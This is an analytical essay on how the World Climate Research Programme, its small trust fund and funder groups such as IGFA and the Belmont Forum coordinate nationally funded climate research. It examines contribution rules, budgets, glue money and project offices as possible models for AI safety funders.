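# Coordinating research without controlling its funding: climate trust funds, funder groups and what they offer AI safety funders

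## Who plans climate research and who pays for it

Since 1980, the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) has planned and coordinated international research on the physical climate, which includes the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land surface. WCRP's *Agreement Between the World Meteorological Organization, the International Council of Scientific Unions* (1993), made between its sponsors, sets two general objectives, which are to find out how predictable the climate is and how much human activity influences it. The programme works mainly on regions of a thousand kilometres or more and on periods from several weeks to several decades. No country can observe or model the climate at that scale alone, so WCRP tries to coordinate many countries' separate work.

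Three parent bodies co-sponsor WCRP. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) is the United Nations agency for weather, climate and water, and it houses WCRP's secretariat in Geneva. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission (IOC) is the marine science organisation of UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural body. The International Science Council (ISC) is non-governmental. According to WCRP, it was formed in 2018, when the International Council for Science (ICSU), a co-sponsor from the start, merged with a council for the social sciences.

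A Joint Scientific Committee (JSC) sets the programme's priorities and proposes its budget. The 1993 agreement gave the committee eighteen members, all scientists, whom the co-sponsors choose jointly, considering the balance between atmospheric, oceanic, hydrological and polar science. The agreement reserved no seats for the bodies that pay for research. The core projects, long-running groups on subjects such as the oceans or the water cycle, sit below the committee, as do the Lighthouse Activities, which WCRP (2026) describes as faster-moving work on new priorities. These groups mostly produce plans, workshops and shared designs for experiments. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, for example, climate modelling centres around the world run the same set of simulations, so that differences in the results come from the models and not from how each centre set up its run.

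WCRP does not control anyone's research budget. The agreement assumes that research establishments within nations do the scientific work, and it defines the programme's aim as coordinating and enhancing their efforts. One of the programme's principal functions is to "identify research priorities for recommendation to national scientific institutes and funding agencies", but agencies do not have to follow the recommendations.

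### Why the money is national

A national funding agency is a public body that awards research grants, usually only to researchers in its own country. Examples include the National Science Foundation in the United States, the Natural Environment Research Council in the United Kingdom and the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft in Germany. In some countries a ministry also pays for research directly, and space agencies such as NASA pay for a good deal of climate science. Almost all of this money comes from taxpayers through national budgets, and the agencies account for it to their national governments. An agency's statutes may not allow it to send a large share of its grants abroad, and an agency that did so would have to explain at home why foreign laboratories deserved the money more than domestic ones.

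Funders' own papers show these limits. The Belmont Forum, a partnership of research funders, has called for better ways to fund research across borders, provided they respect national requirements and statutes (*Providing knowledge for understanding, mitigating, and adapting to global environmental change*). The International Group of Funding Agencies (IGFA) brought together agencies that pay for research on global environmental change. At its October 2014 meeting in Beijing, the agencies discussed a new international programme on social change and sustainability. According to the minutes (IGFA, 2014), Belmont Forum funders did not have to pay into a shared fund and could support researchers in their own countries. Money from Sida, the Swedish development agency, could go to researchers in any country. The minutes also note that some agencies had trouble making long-term commitments of any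 kind.

An agreement between governments is separate from an agreement between agencies, and WCRP needs the second at least as much as the first. The Global Research Alliance's *Brussels Belgium IRCWG Meeting Report Jun 2016* (2016) includes a note, after a presentation on the Belmont Forum, that the agencies in the forum represent themselves and not their countries, though their priorities presumably reflect national policy.

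The JSC adopts a theme, and a group of scientists writes a plan for it. Scientists in each country then apply to their own agency for funding for the parts that interest them. The agency judges these applications by its own rules, alongside applications that have nothing to do with WCRP. The launch of CLIVAR, the core project on the ocean's part in climate variability, shows how much WCRP relies on requests. According to IGFA's *Meeting Report No. 10* (1998), WCRP's director at the time, Hartmut Grassl, told the funders in October 1998 that a conference that December would ask countries for contributions, identify gaps in knowledge and ask for efforts to fill them.

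### The difference in scale

IGFA's survey found that its members spent US$2,114 million on global change research in 1995. Spending in 1999 was probably at least as high, according to IGFA's *Meeting Report No. 12* (2001). WCRP's income is far smaller. Its *Financial Landscape And Opportunities* (2025) forecast an income for 2026 of CHF 950,000 in the best case, and CHF 381,000 if the United States ended its grant and the WMO reduced its contribution. By April 2026, the US grant had ended and the WMO was paying less.

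The ratio between the two figures, close to two thousand to one, is only a rough indication. The figures are three decades apart and in different currencies, and a dollar bought more in 1995. IGFA's total also included research on ecosystems and human societies, while WCRP covers only the physical climate. But even if only a tenth of IGFA's total had gone to the physical climate, the agencies would still have spent well over a hundred times WCRP's best-case income for 2026.

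A second figure supports the same conclusion. When WCRP's sponsors reviewed the programme in 2018, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments, was preparing its sixth report. WMO's *Review of the World Climate Research Programme*, an article on that review, put the nationally funded research that the report would draw on at more than US$4 billion. The article gives no period for the sum, and the WMO, as a sponsor, has an interest in showing how much national money the programme brings together.

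WCRP's income also understates the cost of coordination, because the WMO normally provides office services from its regular budget and individual countries pay for the offices that run the core projects. Most scientists on the committees volunteer or are funded by others. The programme's trust fund, the Joint Climate Research Fund (JCRF), covers the remaining costs, mainly meetings and travel. The first allocation for 2026 gave CLIVAR CHF 40,000 for the whole year.

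### What goes wrong without coordination

Suppose three countries survey the same ocean. Each country's agency pays for a ship to measure temperature and salinity from the surface to the sea floor along one line. Where two of the lines cross, one ship finds the deep water a hundredth of a degree warmer than the other ship did six months earlier. The deep ocean may have warmed, or the two crews may have calibrated their thermometers differently. To tell which, someone would have had to bring the crews together before they sailed to agree on a procedure and check their instruments against each other, and afterwards put the three records into one format.

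That work costs little compared with the ships, but none of the three grants covers it. No agency set out to pay for the use of another country's data, and each benefits if another takes on the work. No agency is at fault, and all three surveys may be excellent. The full picture may also require a fourth line, through waters far from all three countries, that no agency considers its responsibility.

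The World Ocean Circulation Experiment (WOCE), one of WCRP's large projects of the 1990s, was a full-scale survey of this kind. According to IGFA's *Meeting Report No. 9* (1997), almost every country with a serious capacity for oceanography gave time on its research ships, adding up to decades. An office in the English village of Wormley served the project as a whole. By 1998, after eight years at sea, the ships had completed 90 per cent of the planned lines. IGFA used WOCE to illustrate the value of "glue money", its term for money that pays for coordinating and combining research projects rather than for the projects themselves. Its examples include paying for workshops where researchers agree on common methods before they start.

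### The funders' own groups

IGFA, an informal group founded in 1990, was the funders' side of this arrangement. By 1997 its members came from the agencies and ministries of 21 countries and the European Union. They met once a year to share information about funding and to hear from WCRP and its sister programmes on ecosystems and human societies. IGFA could encourage its members to support something, but each agency made its own decision. Those at the 1997 meeting called it the only place where the science programmes and the funding agencies met. They also thought its influence on decisions was rather subtle, and the minutes include a description of it as "socializing decision making".

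The Belmont Forum, which senior administrators of the larger agencies founded in 2009, has gone further by running joint international calls for proposals on environmental change. A project must normally include researchers from at least three countries. According to the Forum's *History*, its members and partners have launched 23 calls and put more than €200 million into 177 projects, or a little over €1 million each. The Forum is voluntary, as IGFA was. When its members discussed its future in 2014, they described it as a "coalition of the willing", with no legal entity behind it.

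IGFA and the Belmont Forum existed side by side for five years. In October 2009, IGFA's members agreed that the Forum would act as their council of principals, the senior body that set strategy. An agency that wanted to join the Forum then had to join IGFA first and be elected from there. A memo to members, Belmont Forum (2015), called this procedure highly confusing and gave that as a reason to merge. The Forum's *History* says IGFA became the Belmont Forum in 2009, but papers written at the time show two bodies until the decision to merge in October 2014, with new terms of reference still awaiting adoption a year later.

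The main dates are:

- 1980: WCRP begins, with the WMO and ICSU as co-sponsors.
- 1990: Agencies that fund global change research form IGFA.
- 1993: The IOC joins WCRP as its third co-sponsor, under a new agreement.
- 2009: Funders found the Belmont Forum, which becomes IGFA's senior council.
- 2014: IGFA decides on 8 October to merge with the Belmont Forum, and the Forum endorses the decision, according to the Belmont Forum's *Beijing meeting report* (2014).

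### Four tools

Over these decades the planners and funders came to rely on four tools, none of which requires an agency to give up control of its grants. A common fund is an account that several bodies pay into, as WCRP's co-sponsors do with the JCRF, to cover meetings and other shared work. A hosted office, or international project office, is a small staff that serves one part of an international programme and is paid for by the host country; in 2000, NASA supported the office of WCRP's project on energy and water. A comparison of spending, which IGFA called a resource assessment, sets what agencies already fund beside what the international programmes say they need; the figure of US$2,114 million comes from one of these. In a joint call, which the Belmont Forum calls a Collaborative Research Action (CRA), several agencies publish one invitation for proposals on a theme and judge the proposals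 together, but each can keep its money for the researchers it is allowed to support.

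## Setting up a small common fund

The JCRF is a special account that the WMO's Secretary-General keeps for the three co-sponsors. Fifteen short clauses in an annex to WCRP's 1993 agreement set out who pays, who decides how much the programme can spend, who releases the money and who gets what remains if the partners separate. Any group of funders that opens a shared account faces the same questions, and the JCRF's later history shows how some of its rules worked in practice.

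### The rules

The sponsors normally contribute equal amounts to each two-year budget. The JSC drafts the budget, and the heads of the three organisations submit it to their own executive bodies, all of which must approve it. If they approve different amounts, the lowest prevails. A sponsor can still give more without the others matching it.

Payments need the Secretary-General's authorisation, which must follow the JSC's recommendations, the agreement and any relevant decisions of the three executive bodies. The WMO's financial regulations apply, including external audit, and the WMO sends the other sponsors a statement of income and spending after each two-year period. The Secretary-General decides how to interpret unclear rules after consulting the heads of the other two organisations.

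Other donors can also contribute. The Secretary-General may accept a grant from, say, a national academy of sciences if the grant's purpose fits the sponsors' aims, and spending from the grant is in addition to the approved budget. Asking the sponsors for more money between budgets takes longer, because the Secretary-General needs the consent of the other two heads and then the approval of all three executive bodies.

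Money left over at the end of the two years stays in the fund and goes back to the part of the budget it came from. Scientific meetings often happen later than planned, and this rule lets a working group keep the money for its workshop if it postpones the workshop from December to February.

A sponsor can end the agreement with two years' notice. If one of the three sponsors withdraws its commitment, or if the JSC stops work, the WMO pays the outstanding bills and the sponsors divide the balance in proportion to their contributions. A single withdrawal therefore empties the fund unless the sponsors agree to change the rule. Outside donors get nothing back. The clause also does not specify whether a donation from a national academy counts towards the share of the International Science Council, to which many academies belong.

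The 1993 agreement replaced one between the WMO and ICSU that had been in force since 1 January 1980. The most obvious change was the addition of the IOC as a third sponsor. Until then, the ocean part of WCRP had its own planning committee. Under IOC's *Principles Governing Co-operation Between Unesco and the International Council of Scientific Unions* (1983), the IOC and an ICSU committee on ocean research approved the planning committee's budget, and its secretary was on the IOC's staff. According to IOC (2005), when the IOC became a full sponsor, it agreed to pay US$200,000 a year (later US$250,000) into the JCRF, and the JSC grew to eighteen members, six of them oceanographers. The 1993 text does not show which financial rules were new, so some may date from 1980.

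The rules have lasted, at least formally. WCRP's *JSC documents* still lists the 1993 text as the agreement between the co-sponsors, even though *Review of the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP)* (Slingo, New and colleagues, 2018), written by a panel the sponsors had appointed, found that practice departed wholly or partly from key parts of the agreement and urged the sponsors to write a new one.

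### How the lowest-level rule works

Suppose sponsor A's executive body approves a contribution of 300, B's approves 250 and C's approves 100, all in thousands of francs. The joint level is then 100 each, or 300 in total. A may individually add 200, and B may add 150. If both do, the fund receives 650, the full amount the three bodies approved. If neither does, the fund receives 300, and A and B keep the other 350.

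The rule protects C because its two richer partners cannot outvote it and make it pay an amount its own board refused. This makes joining safer for an organisation with a small or uncertain income. The rule also keeps the three formally equal, since the annex gives no extra seats or votes for a voluntary top-up.

C's incentives depend on what it expects A and B to do. If they will only match C's contribution, raising it from 100 to 110 francs adds 30 to the fund, and cutting it to 90 removes 30. This gives C a good reason to be generous, since each franc it gives brings three francs of shared work. But if A and B will give 300 and 250 regardless, an extra 10 from C adds only 10, and if C gave nothing, the programme would still have 550 of its 650. The top-up clause therefore protects the budget when the most reluctant partner gives little, but it also removes that partner's main reason to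 contribute.

A top-up gives A and B no formal influence, so either might prefer to spend the extra money on its own climate projects, where it can choose the subject and take the credit.

In the JCRF's early years the sponsors paid equally, according to Slingo and colleagues. The WMO then kept raising its contribution, and the other two could not match the increases. The budget for 2004 and 2005, which IOC reproduced for its members, listed expected contributions of CHF 3,935,400 from the WMO, CHF 786,000 from ICSU and CHF 655,000 from the IOC. Under the rule, the equal part was CHF 655,000 from each sponsor, or just under CHF 2 million in all. The remaining CHF 3.4 million, 63 per cent of the total, was top-up, which the agreement treats as an exception. Nearly all of it came from the WMO.

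These figures fit the idea that the smaller sponsors relied on the largest to pay, but they do not establish it, because a sponsor that cannot pay looks the same in the accounts as one that sees no need to. The three organisations have very different incomes. ICSU was funded mainly by membership fees, the IOC depended on UNESCO's budget, and governments paid the WMO directly. The 2018 panel concluded that each sponsor paid what it could afford.

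### Where the money came from

*WCRP Income Strategy*, a draft by the JSC's chair and vice-chair (Stammer and Cleugh, 2021), has the most detailed account of income. The table below rearranges its figures, in thousands of Swiss francs. The figures up to 2019 come from external audits, and the income for 2020 is an estimate.

| Year | WMO, total | WMO, salaries only | IOC | National contributions | Fund's net assets |
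|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2,042 | 1,318 | 111 | 280 | 1,848 |
| 2016 | 1,653 | 1,533 | 111 | 280 | 1,329 |
| 2017 | 1,593 | 1,613 | 29 | 235 | 1,051 |
| 2018 | 1,601 | 1,059 | 29 | 168 | 1,048 |
| 2019 | 1,209 | 1,258 | 21 | 231 | 559 |
| 2020 | 1,254 | 816 | 23 | 1,015 | 880 |

Income over the six years was CHF 11.9 million, of which 79 per cent came from the WMO, 19 per cent from national contributions and 3 per cent from the IOC. The International Science Council has no column because it paid in nothing directly. According to the paper, the national contributions are mostly connected with the Council, since many come through its member academies.

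Only about CHF 1 million of the WMO's CHF 9.4 million share over six years was left for scientific meetings and planning. Salaries took CHF 7.6 million, and further staff costs, computing and office space took another CHF 0.8 million. In 2017 and 2019, salaries and other charges exceeded the WMO's contribution, and the fund presumably made up the difference.

The original tables need careful reading. The main one lists the fund's net assets beside the income figures and gives CHF 11,883,411 as the total of the assets column. That number is six years of income from all sources, more than thirteen times what the fund held in 2020. National contributions seem to quadruple in 2020, but that year's figure is the first to include the working time that universities and research institutes lend to WCRP, including the authors' own time as chair and vice-chair. A second table disagrees with the first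 on the combined contributions of the IOC and the science council. For 2019, the second table gives CHF 420,000 and the first CHF 252,000. For 2020, the second gives CHF 918,000 and the first CHF 1,038,000. The second table gives exactly CHF 1,038,000 for 2021, so a figure may have been entered under the wrong year. None of this changes the main finding. Without 2020, the WMO's share rises to 84 per cent.

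WCRP's *Budget and Expenditure* (2022) records an income of CHF 624,000 for 2021, with CHF 449,000 from the WMO, CHF 23,000 from the IOC and CHF 152,000 from nine countries. The WMO figure leaves out salaries, which were included in the CHF 1,254,000 recorded for 2020. Without them, the 2020 figure would have been about CHF 438,000.

National payments into the fund did fall. Stammer and Cleugh had put them at more than CHF 500,000 for 2021, and an earlier draft budget, WCRP's *Budget and Finance*, had counted on CHF 354,000. The programme writes to national academies each year to ask for this money, but they are not obliged to respond.

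### What the money buys

In 2019, the last year before the pandemic, the programme spent CHF 613,000 on its activities, leaving aside salaries, consultants and the WMO's annual charges. Stammer and Cleugh divide it as follows:

- CHF 204,000 for the four core projects
- CHF 148,000 for modelling, data and observations
- CHF 84,000 for the JSC
- CHF 79,000 for WCRP's fortieth anniversary
- CHF 52,000 for running the secretariat, including staff travel
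- CHF 39,000 for the Grand Challenges, groups that worked for a limited time on pressing questions such as melting ice
- CHF 7,000 for everything else, including training and regional work

The anniversary cost twice as much as the Grand Challenges, and the year's income was far below the total. The WMO's payment went to staff and charges, which left about CHF 145,000 from the IOC and national contributions. The fund's net assets fell by CHF 489,000 over the year.

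Each core project received CHF 51,000 on average, enough for about 25 trips a year if bringing one scientist to a meeting costs CHF 2,000. A core project can use these trips to gather its steering group and hold a workshop, concentrating the money on people whose institutions will not pay. Most of the voluntary national money went on this kind of travel.

A fund of this size can pay for meetings, the drafting of a plan, and a small secretariat to keep a record of what everyone agreed. It can also produce common protocols, probably its most valuable product. For the sixth round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, national funders paid for the models, the scientists who ran them and the supercomputers. Slingo and colleagues estimated this investment at more than US$3 billion and called the sponsors' spending on meetings tiny in comparison. The panel was arguing for a larger budget,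 and its comparison does not show that the meetings caused the investment. Many centres would have built and run climate models anyway, but the meetings gave them a shared set of experiments. ICSU's earlier *Review of the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP)* (2009) similarly judged that the programme's greatest strength was its international networking, meaning that it helped scientists collaborate and set joint objectives.

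The fund cannot pay for the research itself. An average Belmont Forum project costs a little over €1 million, which is more than WCRP spent on all its coordination in 2019. The fund also cannot penalise a country that ignores the plan. If an agency declines to pay for a ship in the plan, the JSC can ask again, ask a different country or change the plan. It could in theory stop paying for that country's scientists to attend meetings, but those scientists are the people best placed to persuade the agency.

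A programme with no power over others still has to make choices about its own money. Slingo and colleagues could not tell how WCRP divided its resources between the core projects and the Grand Challenges, and found that it had trouble ending less important work. When a programme adds groups faster than its budget grows, each group's share shrinks until it pays for little more than an annual meeting.

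### Unpaid work

WCRP probably depends more on volunteer work than on cash. Stammer and Cleugh estimate that about 5,500 scientists do coordination work for it voluntarily. They list 17 members of the JSC, 1,200 people in the core activities, 4,200 participants in workshops and conferences, and 1,200 in regional consultations, which add up to 6,617. Some people may belong to more than one group, or the estimate may leave out the regional consultations, since the other groups add up to 5,417. They do not explain the difference.

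The number of volunteers depends mostly on who counts as one. Someone who attends one conference contributes much less than someone who chairs a working group for four years, and conference and workshop participants are the largest group on the list. Counting only the JSC and the core activities reduces the number to about 1,200. But Slingo and colleagues estimate that about 3,000 scientists are involved in the activities of SPARC alone, the core project on the stratosphere.

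If each of the 1,200 people in the narrow count gave ten working days a year, they would contribute 12,000 days, equal to about 55 people working full time. The secretariat in Geneva had four posts in 2021. Ten days is only an illustration, as no one seems to have measured the real figure. Estimates differ even for the chair and vice-chair, whose own paper puts their contribution at about a fifth of their time in one place and two to four days a week in another.

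WCRP doesn't pay for this work. Universities, weather services and research institutes pay the salaries, mostly from national public money, and in effect give the programme their employees' time. A new fund that plans to rely on volunteers should find out early whether their employers will allow this. It should also give the volunteers some say. Members of the JSC told the panel in 2017 that their suggestions were ignored and that they had become reluctant to give their time.

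### Choices for a new fund

Equal shares are simple, give every partner the same standing, and suit partners of similar wealth. Where incomes differ as much as those of WCRP's sponsors, the equal share tends to settle at what the poorest can afford, and one rich partner ends up covering the rest with top-ups that nobody has negotiated. Partners can instead scale their shares from the start, for example to each member's research budget. In the invented case above, A, B and C would pay in the ratio 6:5:2. If A and B insisted on keeping that ratio, a cut in C's payment from 100 to 50 would shrink the whole fund from 650 to 325, an even bigger loss than under equal shares. It therefore seems safer to fix the scaled amounts for several years and to agree beforehand what happens if someone pays late or pays less than agreed. The partners also need to decide whether larger payers get more votes,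 which they do not under the 1993 rules.

Letting an existing organisation hold the account saves a lot of trouble, because it already has auditors, a payroll and rules on travel. The WMO also absorbs many of the administrative costs, but the partners must accept the host's prices and procedures. WCRP's four posts in Geneva follow the UN salary scale and cost CHF 1.2 million a year, including running costs and staff travel. The host usually contributes the most, employs the staff and signs every payment. As a safeguard, JCRF payments must follow the JSC's recommendations, but this works only if people insist on it. Slingo and colleagues report that a former director of WCRP treated the budget as his own privilege, although the agreement says the committee should draft it. A new fund could avoid that dispute by stating in its rules who may move money between budget lines and by sending the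 committee regular accounts.

Earmarking, which lets a donor restrict a gift to one purpose, brings in money that a fund would not otherwise get. The panel thought that an agency such as the US National Science Foundation would more readily support a particular product, such as a dataset of global value, than a broad theme. Sponsors also earmark money, as the WMO did in 2021 when it added to its basic contribution for a prize, fellowships and WCRP's training academy. But few donors choose to pay for the accountant or the committee's annual meeting, and a donor may later restrict money that it used to give without conditions. The IOC had for some time met its share of the JCRF from an unrestricted US grant. By 2005 the United States had earmarked that money, and the IOC's payments had fallen short of its promised US$250,000 a year. A new fund can reasonably accept earmarked gifts if it takes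 a fixed percentage of each for shared costs and declines those that would draw staff away from the agreed plan.

The size of the reserve depends on what the fund has promised and when its income arrives. At the end of 2019 the JCRF held about eleven months' worth of that year's spending on activities. Then the pandemic stopped travel, and in 2021 the programme spent only CHF 190,000, or 17 per cent of what it had allocated. By the end of that year WCRP had assets of CHF 1,488,000, more than two years' income. A reserve that large protects the fund, but donors may ask why it needs their money. In WCRP's draft budget for 2021, the secretariat had already suggested that groups should not automatically keep everything they had failed to spend in 2020. It proposed giving every group a larger allocation and considering further requests case by case.

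The next two budgets set spending at CHF 1,604,500 in 2022 and CHF 1,277,000 in 2023, against expected income of about CHF 730,000 a year. If every group had spent its full allocation, CHF 70,500 of the reserve would have remained at the end of 2023, enough for about three weeks. The real risk was smaller, because the budgets left out some promised income for a large conference and groups rarely spend everything. The reserve was useful for the conference because its organisers needed CHF 415,000 in the 2022 budget, largely to cover costs in advance. Income also tends to arrive late. By 20 June 2022 the programme had spent CHF 514,000, while countries had paid CHF 55,000 of an expected CHF 130,000, not counting the larger US and UK grants.

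A fund that only pays for meetings can cancel them when money runs short, so it needs perhaps half a year's spending in reserve. A fund that employs people needs more. The JCRF, for instance, has to cover redundancy payments for its Geneva staff, which it would owe just when a sponsor had stopped paying.

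## Getting national agencies to pay for coordination

WCRP's trust fund can pay to bring scientists to a meeting, but it has little money for staff to prepare the meeting and follow up on what the scientists agreed. WCRP turned to the national agencies for these staff, as did three other programmes. The International Geosphere-Biosphere Programme (IGBP) covered the planet's chemistry and biology, the International Human Dimensions Programme (IHDP) covered people's part in environmental change, and DIVERSITAS covered biodiversity.

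IGFA tried to make these requests routine. In 1996 it adopted a procedure for setting up offices, and in 1997 it adopted the idea of glue money. In 2000 it asked its members to sign a statement of what funders and programmes would do for each other.

### What glue money pays for

In its 1997 report, IGFA distinguished two types of glue money, one for staffed offices and one for integration work, which combines the results of separate projects. The report at first lists three types because it counts the programmes' central secretariats separately from the offices of individual projects.

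Much of the integration work happens in workshops. Researchers agree on common methods and data formats and compare their models, and at certain points the whole network meets to combine what it has learned and plan its next steps. For example, an IGBP network studied how ecosystems respond to extra carbon dioxide. Its outdoor experiments, which release the gas over growing plants, are expensive, so the members planned together where to put them, agreed on protocols and held a series of workshops to combine the findings.

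IGFA considered the offices essential to the rest. Scientists can apply for funding for workshops, postdoctoral posts and joint modelling through ordinary peer review, but senior scientists are busy, so an office's scientific officers usually do the preparatory work. In IGBP's experience, projects with a properly staffed office achieved most of their objectives this way, while those without one did much worse. The report gives two to four officers per project in one passage and five or six in another, perhaps because the second figure includes postdoctoral researchers.

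An agency can supply glue money in several ways:

- It can let scientists add a small sum for coordination to their ordinary grant applications. The network then combines these sums to pay for joint work.
- It can open a national fund for integration work, or accept proposals for such work in its regular competitions.
- It can pay an international project office, either directly or through a national office.

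Many agencies already used a mixture of these in 1997. Adding coordination money to ordinary grants requires the least change at the agency, but a workshop that depends on ten grants in ten countries needs ten sets of reviewers to approve the extra line. IGFA asked its members to tell both applicants and reviewers that they were willing to pay for coordination, presumably because a reviewer might otherwise think the extra line was padding. A separate national fund avoids this problem because applications for coordination money compete only with each other. Paying an office directly is the best way to cover salaries for several years, but it requires the most from the agency.

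### What it costs and whether it pays

IGFA put the cost of glue money at 1 to 2 per cent of the total value of the projects it connects. Suppose a network has forty projects, each with a three-year grant of US$500,000. The projects are worth US$20 million in total, so the glue money would be between US$200,000 and US$400,000. While planning a survey in 1998, IGFA priced a coordinator's work at US$100,000 a year and a workshop at US$50,000. At those prices, US$400,000 would pay for two workshops and a coordinator for all three years, while US$200,000 would pay for the workshops and only one year of the coordinator's work.

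In 2000 IGBP's director, Will Steffen, told IGFA that the project offices with budgets of around US$500,000 were doing very well. If that is a yearly budget, it equals 1 to 2 per cent of the research the office serves only if that research is worth US$25 million to US$50 million a year. A smaller field would have to spend a higher percentage on its office or run a smaller one.

The estimate came from IGBP's experience, and the 1997 report does not show how it was calculated. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as coordination. When IGFA asked its members in 2000 how they supported coordination, they interpreted "glue money" so differently that IGFA struggled to summarise their answers.

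The evidence for the benefits is weaker. IGFA estimated that glue money returned many times its cost, a "very high benefit/cost ratio", but supported this with only three examples. These were WOCE, the ocean survey; the IGBP network on carbon dioxide; and TOGA COARE, a WCRP experiment on how the tropical ocean and the atmosphere affect each other. In TOGA COARE, meteorologists and oceanographers used workshops and planning meetings to combine their work more closely than before, and agricultural planners used the results to prepare for extreme weather.

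IGFA did not estimate the value of the benefits in any of these cases or compare them with similar projects that had no glue money. All three were successes, and IGFA chose them to persuade its members to pay. IGBP's remark about projects with and without good offices comes closest to a comparison, but it includes no project names or numbers. An agency will also more readily pay for an office if the project is already doing well, so a project's success may be the reason it has a good office.

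A more modest argument does not depend on the ratio. In the invented network above, even the larger sum of US$400,000 is less than the cost of one project, so coordination pays for itself if it saves one project in forty from producing data that nobody else can use. Johannes Karte, of the German agency DFG, said at IGFA's 1998 meeting that spending on glue was low compared with other overheads.

### The Oslo procedure

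IGFA's members agreed on a procedure for project offices at their meeting in Oslo in the autumn of 1996. As set out in IGFA (1996), it works roughly as follows:

1. The project's international scientific committee drafts terms of reference, which cover the office's tasks, its practical needs and a proposed budget.
2. The committee approaches a national agency that might take the lead.
3. The committee and the agency choose a host organisation. They also decide whether the office will be independent of the host, autonomous within it or simply a part of it.
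4. The agency commits money for at least three to five years. If it wants the office but can pay only part of the cost, it takes the lead in finding the rest through IGFA.
5. The host manages the office's money and salaries through its normal administration, and helps with matters such as visas and work permits.
6. The parties agree on any extension well before the funding period ends. If the agency cannot continue, it takes the lead in looking for other support among IGFA's members.

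The core staff is a director who concentrates on the science, a deputy who splits their time between science and management, and an assistant. IGFA apparently never settled whether this was a rule. In the clause, offices "(should) (often)" have such a staff, and IGFA reprinted it unchanged in 2000, with both words still in brackets.

The procedure suits national agencies because an agency pays an institution in its own country for a named project over a fixed period, which is easier to justify at home than a payment to Geneva. The scientific committee gets staff without employing anyone. Neither has to negotiate with twenty other agencies unless the lead agency runs short of money.

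Three to five years is still shorter than many projects. WOCE's ships spent eight years at sea, so an office on these terms would have needed at least one renewal before the ships finished. In October 2000, IGFA heard that seven offices across the programmes were approaching the end of their normal funding periods.

An office is not always at risk when its funding is due to expire. In 1998 WCRP's director told IGFA that the office of GEWEX, the core project on energy and water, was in danger of losing its funding. Two years later his successor, David Carson, said GEWEX's expiry date only reflected the timing of the American grant, which he expected to continue. Renewing funding early is useful partly because it shows which offices are really at risk.

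### Who pays for WCRP's offices

Carson described the payers to IGFA in 2000, and Stammer and Cleugh listed them again in 2021. The table combines the two accounts.

| Office | Main support in 2000 | Main support in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| GEWEX (energy and water) | NASA | NASA |
| CLIVAR (ocean and climate variability) | Natural Environment Research Council, UK, with help from abroad | First Institute of Oceanography, China; Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology; several US agencies for a US office |
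| SPARC (stratosphere) | Three French agencies | German Aerospace Center |
| CliC (ice and snow) | Norway, with a contribution from Japan | University of Bergen, Norway |
| CMIP (model comparison) | Not listed | European Space Agency |

By 2021, South Korea also hosted an office for forecasts from weeks to months ahead, and Sweden hosted one for regional climate modelling. NASA paid for GEWEX at both dates, but SPARC and CLIVAR had moved to other countries. A project can therefore outlast its first host if the scientists find another in time.

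The offices bring in more than half of what WCRP counts as income. Stammer and Cleugh put the offices' share for 2020 and 2021 together at 59 per cent, or about CHF 6.5 million of CHF 10.9 million. The WMO provided 23 per cent, and sources connected with the other two sponsors provided 18 per cent. These figures are estimates from June 2021, when the CMIP office, worth about CHF 900,000 a year, had not yet opened. The paper's text gives CHF 3.6 million for the offices in 2020, but its table gives CHF 2.8 million, and the 59 per cent follows from the table.

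The apparent rapid growth in the offices' share of income may come from an estimate. The same paper puts that share at only 46 per cent for 2015 to 2018, but it estimates the earlier office figures from those for 2020 and 2021. The 46 per cent implies about CHF 1.7 million a year, while the paper states elsewhere that the offices also received almost CHF 3 million in the years before 2020. At that level, their share would already have been close to 60 per cent.

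The CHF 2.8 million for 2020 is more than four times what WCRP spent from its own budget on activities in 2019. But WCRP cannot move this money around. If it decides that ice needs more attention than the stratosphere, for example, it cannot transfer an officer from a German-funded office to a Norwegian one.

Agencies can also help an office without sending it money. Carson told IGFA that the most direct and cost-effective contribution would be to lend active scientists to WCRP's offices. The agency would keep paying a researcher from its own country, which its rules may allow even if they rule out a grant to a foreign office.

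### From memorandum to statement

At its 1999 meeting in Beijing, IGFA decided to put the commitments of agencies and programmes in writing. Its steering committee and staff group drafted a memorandum of understanding and sent it to members to discuss at home before they met in Zurich in October 2000. According to IGFA's minutes, the first comments there were mostly about whether the agencies needed such a document and what status it would have.

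A small group then revised the draft, turning the memorandum into a "Statement on the mode of operation". The group removed the word "national" throughout, merged the last two articles and deleted much of their legal language. In the final discussion, members noted that some of the bodies involved were not legal entities. However, "will" became "shall", normally the firmer word in an agreement, though the duties the agencies accepted with it were all procedural.

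In the final text, dated 25 October 2000, all parties promise their best efforts to secure adequate and stable funding for coordination. ICSU and the four programmes must:

- tell agencies well in advance about activities that will probably need new money
- encourage their scientists to look for money at the national level
- submit their requests in good time and in a form that meets review requirements

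The agencies must:

- have a procedure through which programmes and scientists can ask for coordination money
- explain the procedure and announce any changes to it
- name a contact for requests
- exchange information and coordinate their policies through IGFA

The statement also applies the Oslo procedure to new offices in all four programmes.

No agency promised a sum, a share of the costs or a date by which it would answer a request. All cooperation is subject to the availability of funds and to the laws of each agency's country. Any party can leave with 90 days' notice, whereas WCRP's sponsors must give two years' notice. The funding clause is reasonable, because an agency whose parliament votes its budget every year cannot promise money it does not yet have. But it also means that an agency could sign and contribute nothing without breaking the agreement.

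The statement could still save the programmes some work. A programme that approaches twenty agencies faces twenty sets of forms and deadlines, which are easier to handle with a named contact at each agency. An agency also has more time to find money if the programme asks before the agency has settled its budget.

IGFA asked for signatures by 1 January 2001. By that October, according to IGFA's *Meeting Report No. 13* (2002), eleven agencies, three of the four programmes and ICSU had signed, and IGFA planned to remind the rest. The report does not name the signatories. IGFA's members came from 21 countries and the European Union, so at least half of these had no agency that had signed, even though signing cost nothing.

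At the same meeting, the members considered a request to share the cost of one staff post in the secretariat of a partnership on global observations, to which IGFA belonged. They decided that sharing the cost was not appropriate at that time.

### The appeals for IHDP and DIVERSITAS

IHDP needed money for its central work. It restarted in 1996 with ICSU as a new co-sponsor, and moved its head office from Geneva to Bonn after Switzerland withdrew its support and Germany offered to pay. IGFA had offered in 1995 to explore a joint funding effort, but its survey of members in spring 1996 got "only a very partial response", according to the working group's report to IGFA.

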